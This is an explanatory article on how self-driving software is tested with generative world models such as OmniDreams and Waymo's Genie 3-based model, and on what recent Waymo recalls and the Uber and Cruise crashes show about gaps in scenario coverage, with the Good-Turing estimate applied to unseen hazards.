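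*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates realistic driving video. NVIDIA developed it from Cosmos, its general video model, using about 21,000 hours of driving. The model receives a first image, a written prompt and a simple drawing of the scene, with boxes for vehicles and lines for lanes, and generates video that should match the drawing. AlpaSim can use this video in place of reconstructed images.

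To check this, NVIDIA ran standard detection software on the generated video and compared the results with the drawing. The final real-time version scored 0.400 for vehicles, slightly better than the 0.378 of the original, slower model, so the speedup didn't make vehicles harder to detect or move them out of place. The test doesn't measure whether a vehicle would be as easy to detect in real camera footage of fog.

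The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or about half a second of video at 30 frames per second. During that time, every vehicle follows a path the simulator fixed in advance. A car at 10 metres per second travels about 5 metres before it can respond to anything new, so the simulator could produce a collision that the real system would have avoided.

NVIDIA also turned the model into a driving policy, which had collisions in 4.2% of 574 reconstructed scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. This suggests that learning to predict video helps a network drive, but the collision rate doesn't measure how realistic the generated video is. NVIDIA separately compares how driving policies perform in OmniDreams and in NuRec reconstructions, but even perfect agreement would only show that the two simulators are consistent with each other.

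### Does video cover what the fleet never saw?

Waymo says Genie 3's training lets the company explore situations that its fleet never directly observed. This is plausible for an object's appearance. Genie 3's training data probably includes many elephants, while recordings of Waymo's drives probably include few or none. If the driving software fails to detect an elephant-sized object in the generated images, engineers have learned something useful even if the elephant's skin looks slightly wrong.

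The case for lidar is weaker. The model can learn how cars and trees reflect laser pulses from recordings that contain both kinds of data, but it has to extrapolate for rare objects. Still water, for example, reflects much of a pulse away from the sensor, so a real lidar may register nothing there, or a false surface below the road. If the model produces a neat, flat surface, the car may handle the simulated flood better or worse than a real one.

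You also can't reliably tell from an image how deep floodwater is. Water ten centimetres deep can look much the same from the car as water sixty centimetres deep, which may carry the car away. The flooded cul-de-sac therefore shows that Waymo can generate an image of a hazard its software failed to handle in San Antonio, but not that a test in this scene would have revealed the failure.

Changing the weather raises a similar problem. In OmniDreams, a prompt can cover the road in snow, but other parts of AlpaSim compute the car's motion. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second brakes for an obstacle 30 metres ahead. On a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 16 metres. On snow, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres and hits the obstacle at roughly 10 metres per second. If engineers change only the prompt, the simulated car still stops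 before the obstacle, because the road looks snowy but has the grip of dry asphalt.

Human reactions are even harder to simulate. A driver who meets an elephant may stop to film it, reverse away or follow the car in front. Online video shows some of these reactions, but it is a poor guide to how often each happens because people are more likely to upload dramatic events. If an engineer sets the other drivers' behaviour through the layout controls, the simulated reactions reflect what the engineer expects.

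Someone also has to ask the world model for a scene. Before the San Francisco launch, Waymo's scenario list lacked many cases of ordinary vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways. A world model could easily have generated those scenes, but nobody had thought to request them.

### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Dashcam footage comes from real events, so it can supply scenes that engineers did not imagine. Prompts take little effort to write, and an algorithm could vary them the way adversarial searches vary speeds and distances. Engineers can examine each failure and discard those that depend on impossible physics.

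This last answer doesn't help with missed failures, such as a car that passes only because the simulated road has too much grip.

Another answer is to combine the two methods. NVIDIA has trained a version of OmniDreams to repair blurred or missing parts of reconstructed images. This keeps the layout of a real street and may fix much of the damage that appears when the car leaves its recorded route. But the repaired area is still a guess. If the recording never showed what was behind a parked van, the model can fill the gap with empty pavement or a child, and both may look equally convincing.

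Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses. For driving, the missing evidence is a comparison of the model's output with real events it could not have learned from.

### An experiment with unfamiliar events

Waymo could run such a comparison, because its fleet keeps meeting unusual situations:

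1. Freeze the world model and one version of the driving software. Train a second world model of the same size on the same driving data, but without Genie 3's video training.
2. Over the following year, collect 300 events of kinds that are absent from the driving data. Record some on a track, using smoke, animal-shaped dummies and water of known depth.
3. Have an outside team give both models the first second of each recording, the car's actual movements and a short description of the event. Each model generates the rest 20 times.
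4. Run the frozen driving software on the real and generated sensor data. Compare when it detects the hazard and what it plans to do.

The second model is the important control. Suppose the software misses the hazard in 60 of the 300 real events. If the model with video training reproduces 45 of these failures and the second model reproduces 20, with a similar number of false alarms, the result would strongly support Waymo's claim. If both reproduce 20, the video training may have made the scenes more convincing to people without making them better tests.

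The track events would also allow a closed-loop comparison with a real car, including its brakes and tyres. The experiment would provide less evidence about how other drivers react, because 300 unusual events would contain only a few examples of each reaction.

Waymo could test how well its engineers anticipate unusual events at the same time. Before the year starts, the engineers would list every unusual scene they would request, and the outside team would later check how many of the 300 events were on the list. If only 100 were, Waymo would have left the other 200 untested even with a perfect world model.

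## Failures that surfaced on public roads

Waymo's cars have handled some hazards on public roads badly, and several of these cases led to recalls. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and the planned remedy to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where and when the cars may drive. The reports are public, but Waymo writes its own, so the explanations are the company's.

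A testing programme can miss a failure through one of four gaps:

- The hazard is absent from the tests.
- The hazard is in the tests, but the testers accept a response that turns out to be wrong.
- The tests include each part of the situation, but never the combination.
- A fix for an earlier failure works in the cases that engineers tried, but not in related ones.

Waymo doesn't publish its release scenarios, so matching a failure to a gap is mostly inference from what the car did.

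### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

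The car had detected the water, so the failure was in its response. The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop". One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, because the driver behind may not react in time. Slowing down would then be a reasonable compromise for a shallow puddle, and Waymo's tests may have accepted it for deeper water too, which would be the second gap. Alternatively, Waymo may have tested floods only on slow streets, leaving the combination of deep water and a fast road untested.

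About two months earlier, Waymo had shown a simulated flood among the examples for its Waymo World Model, so someone at the company had thought of the hazard. Waymo has not disclosed whether its release tests included floods. The simulated flood was in a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, so a car could have stopped correctly there and still driven into the water in San Antonio.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, so a rule based on such warnings might well have kept the car away. But this remedy narrows the operational design domain without changing how the car decides what to do when it reaches floodwater.

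Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the restriction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May for this reason. Those streets may have been too slow for the restriction to cover, or the weather information may have missed them. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo was still developing a full remedy when it issued the recall.

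### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls are the clearest example of fixes that failed. This table combines the June recall report with later press accounts of the November recall.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software |
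| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Added restrictions on November 10 and 11, then halted driverless freeway service nationwide |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first 13 incidents. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite warning signs and police lights in the distance.

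Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and all the driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

The failures recurred in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall documents, describes lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The last three incidents happened three days after Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways.

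California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The DMV cited two incidents, which the Straits Times article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to November 5 and 6. In the first, three Waymos entered a construction zone. In the second, a Waymo tried to pass police cars conducting a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Hogan writes that he was confused the first time he saw one, but slowed down and stayed behind.

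The fourth gap fits best, though the evidence isn't conclusive. A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, so software that had become better at recognising roadworks might still misread it. The autumn incidents in the recall documents start on October 1, more than three months after freeway service resumed. If there were no incidents in the summer, a later software release might have caused the autumn ones, or the cars might have encountered more closures.

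The 13 incidents happened on only three dates, so they may provide less evidence that a fix works than 13 independent incidents would. If the cars on each date met the same closure, the incidents cover only three different closures. Suppose the new software would still fail at one closure in ten. It would pass a test at three independent sites 73% of the time (0.9³), but a test at 13 independent sites only 25% of the time. Replaying all 13 incidents might be closer to the three-site test than to the 13-site test.

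The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported on November 30 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo still had no final fix. California's freeway ban will last until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive safely on freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

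### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall followed a crash on May 8, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes using the recall documents. A police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the intersection looked clear, the Waymo drove in and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

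Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what is probably Waymo's report of the same crash, although the exact date is missing. It describes a collision at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, with property damage and no reported injuries.

*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported on an independent evaluation that gave Waymo good evidence that its cars could follow hand signals. The Austin car recognized the officer's signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. The most likely gap in testing is the combination of a stop signal and a blocked view. An evaluation in which the officer stays visible could be accurate and still miss this failure.

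The fix also requires a judgement about how long the car should retain an officer's stop signal. Two seconds is too short if a passing lorry hides the officer for longer, but if the car retains the signal indefinitely, it may block the road after the officer has left. Useful tests would therefore vary how long the officer is hidden and include cases in which the hidden officer leaves, hands over to a colleague, or waves the car on.

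Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company linked only this one crash to the defect. But crash counts understate such errors, because a car that wrongly sets off into an empty intersection doesn't hit anything.

### School buses that the cars should have waited for

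American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on before the bus driver had retracted the arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an older feature and a newer software release. The feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and had not caused this before. The release, dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a Waymo waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path.

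Either this combination was untested or the tests didn't reveal its effect. The case also supports the warning by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about relying on miles driven with old software to judge new software, since Waymo's tens of millions of miles with the earlier predictions were no evidence of how the feature would behave with the new ones.

The way Waymo grades its tests may have contributed. Its collision-avoidance programme counts simulated collisions and likely serious injuries. A car that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is in the road causes neither, so the programme would not count it as a failure. Another of Waymo's testing programmes may check whether the car obeys the stop arm. If none does, the second gap applies too.

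Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, 2025, and decided in December to recall the 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The installation ran until November 17, so some of the five may have involved cars still without the fix.

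That can't explain the later violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA intends to find out whether the fix did not generalise or the later violations had a different cause.

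NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymos passing school buses after one came from a side street to the right of a stopped bus and drove in front of it. A test in which the car approaches from behind would not cover this case. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't see every violation.

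### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Two earlier crashes had much worse consequences. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres.

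The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This is the first gap, in the design as well as the tests. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road; she was looking at her phone.

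In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and the California DMV found that it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said in its report to NHTSA that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

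Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but it was disastrous here because a person was under the car. The third gap seems to fit this failure best, because the failure required an earlier collision, a person thrown into the car's path, and a wrong conclusion about where the car had been hit. Tested alone, the pull-over manoeuvre would probably have seemed safe.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo estimates that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers. Earlier Waymo figures, quoted by BGR, were 80% fewer crashes with any injury, 91% fewer with serious injury, and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. At 170 million miles, Waymo described its cars as 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which is also a reduction of about 92%.

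Sources outside the company offer some support. In its November article on the freeway ban, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. BGR cites an Ars Technica review that found human drivers responsible for the vast majority of Waymo's reported crashes. The record also includes serious cases. In January, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

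The failures behind the recalls are rare per trip. In May, Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips, though the rate per freeway trip must be higher. Of the five recalls above, only the one for hand signals involved a collision with another vehicle.

A person who drives into roadworks rarely ends up in a federal filing, whereas Waymo records what every car does and has to report defects. This difference is a strong argument against treating each recall as proof that the cars are unsafe. Judging the freeway incidents fairly would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Waymo's Safety Board looked at this kind of evidence for school buses and still decided on a recall.

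But the crash record is weak evidence about these hazards. Waymo's human benchmark does not cover freeways, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how safe its cars are around freeway construction. An average also changes little when a new danger appears. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 5. If a Waymo then hit a group of road workers, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 94%. The DMV acted on 11 November without waiting for such a crash, which seems reasonable because people working behind cones rely on the lane being closed.

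### What full coverage leaves out

Testers often report coverage, the share of a defined set of scenarios that they have run. The 7,776 tests in the earlier example of a car turning left include every combination of the chosen values, so coverage is 100%. If the testers add water depth as a variable with six values, coverage falls to a sixth. If they also vary whether an officer is visible or hidden, it falls to a twelfth, even though the car and the tests haven't changed.

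Let x be everything the testers vary and z everything they hold fixed, such as a dry road, with z₀ as its fixed value. If the car passes at every value of x, the tests show that it doesn't fail when z = z₀. On the road, the probability of failure could still be as high as P(z ≠ z₀), the probability that something the testers held fixed is different. The tests don't estimate this probability, and the testers may not even know what z contains.

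Some of the conditions missing from simulations involve a whole fleet. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco. According to a Waymo filing with CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. During the main part of the power cut, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge for its fleet. A simulation of one car at one dark signal can't show what happens when hundreds of cars may need help at the same time.

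Random driving on real roads has an advantage here because it samples dimensions nobody listed. The 3/n bound therefore holds without a list of hazards, but only for the places and seasons in which the fleet has driven.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It covers a working camera that can't detect a pedestrian in low sun and a planner that follows a wrong specification, but not a brake that fails.

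It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Developers test the known scenarios and reduce the risk from the hazardous ones by improving the system or restricting its use, as Waymo did with floods. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through random tests and road driving, and keep monitoring after release. The aim is to make the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios acceptably small.

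This grouping is useful, but "known" can mean several things. Waymo knew about floods in the sense that it had simulated one, but it may not have known that its cars would slow down and then drive into the water. A scenario can also move from one group to another after a software update. Waiting for a school bus was apparently safe before August 2025 and became hazardous when the software's predictions changed.

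Under some assumptions, developers can estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a kind they haven't seen, although the standard doesn't give the number of unknown hazardous scenarios and no test list can.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing failures as they appear may never make a self-driving car safe enough. His argument depends on how the remaining failures are spread across different types.

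Suppose two systems have the same total rate of incidents. The first has 10 equally common kinds of incident. After 40 incidents, the developer will probably have seen nearly all 10 kinds, and fixing every kind seen would remove about 98.5% of future incidents on average. The second has 1,000 equally common kinds. After 40 incidents, the developer will have seen about 39 of them, and fixing all 39 would remove only about 4% of future incidents, despite requiring roughly four times as many fixes.

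Koopman calls a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. If surprises on the road are like this, a developer could spend years driving, finding failures and fixing them without much improvement. He concludes that the car must be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely.

A good fix often covers more than one kind of hazard. Software that learns to stay behind a slow police car may also handle a slow snowplough, and slowing down helps with elephants as well as fallen trees. But the recalls show how hard it is to find a response that is always safe. The San Antonio car slowed for the water when it needed to stop, and Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. On a freeway, stopping unexpectedly can cause a crash behind the car.

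The heavy tail of unusual situations also explains only part of Waymo's recent record. Roadworks and school buses are everyday hazards known to every developer, and both problems recurred after Waymo had tried to fix them. A longer list of unusual situations would not have prevented those incidents. Floods and hidden traffic officers fit Koopman's argument better, although neither is especially unusual.

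### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good-Turing estimate is a simple way to judge how far a developer is from having seen every kind of incident. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n incidents include N₁ kinds that have occurred exactly once, then:

probability that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ N₁/n

Suppose a developer has 40 incidents, and 12 kinds appear once each. The estimate is 12/40, or 30%.

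An incident removed at random from the 40 can stand in for the next one. The chance that its kind does not appear among the other 39 is exactly 12/40, because 12 of the 40 are the only incidents of their kind.

The algebra gives nearly the same result. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected chance of a new kind after n incidents is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds.

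By this estimate, about 30% of the original incident rate would remain even if the developer fixed every kind of problem seen so far, perfectly and without causing new failures. If each fix prevented only 80% of the incidents it targeted, 44% would remain (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44).

With only 40 incidents, the true chance of a new kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The method also assumes that incidents are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. Waymo's freeway incidents violate the first assumption, since seven happened on the same day in the same region. Counting them separately would make construction zones look more thoroughly explored than they are. Software updates and new cities also change the probabilities.

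The result also depends on what counts as a kind of incident. Waymo's November incidents were repeats if every closed freeway lane is the same kind, but the attempt to pass the police cars was new if a police traffic break differs from a lane closed with cones. The developer should define these kinds before counting, because broader ones lower the estimate without making the car safer. A rare kind can also be far more harmful than a common one, so a 30% chance that the next incident is of a new kind does not mean new kinds will cause 30% of the injuries.
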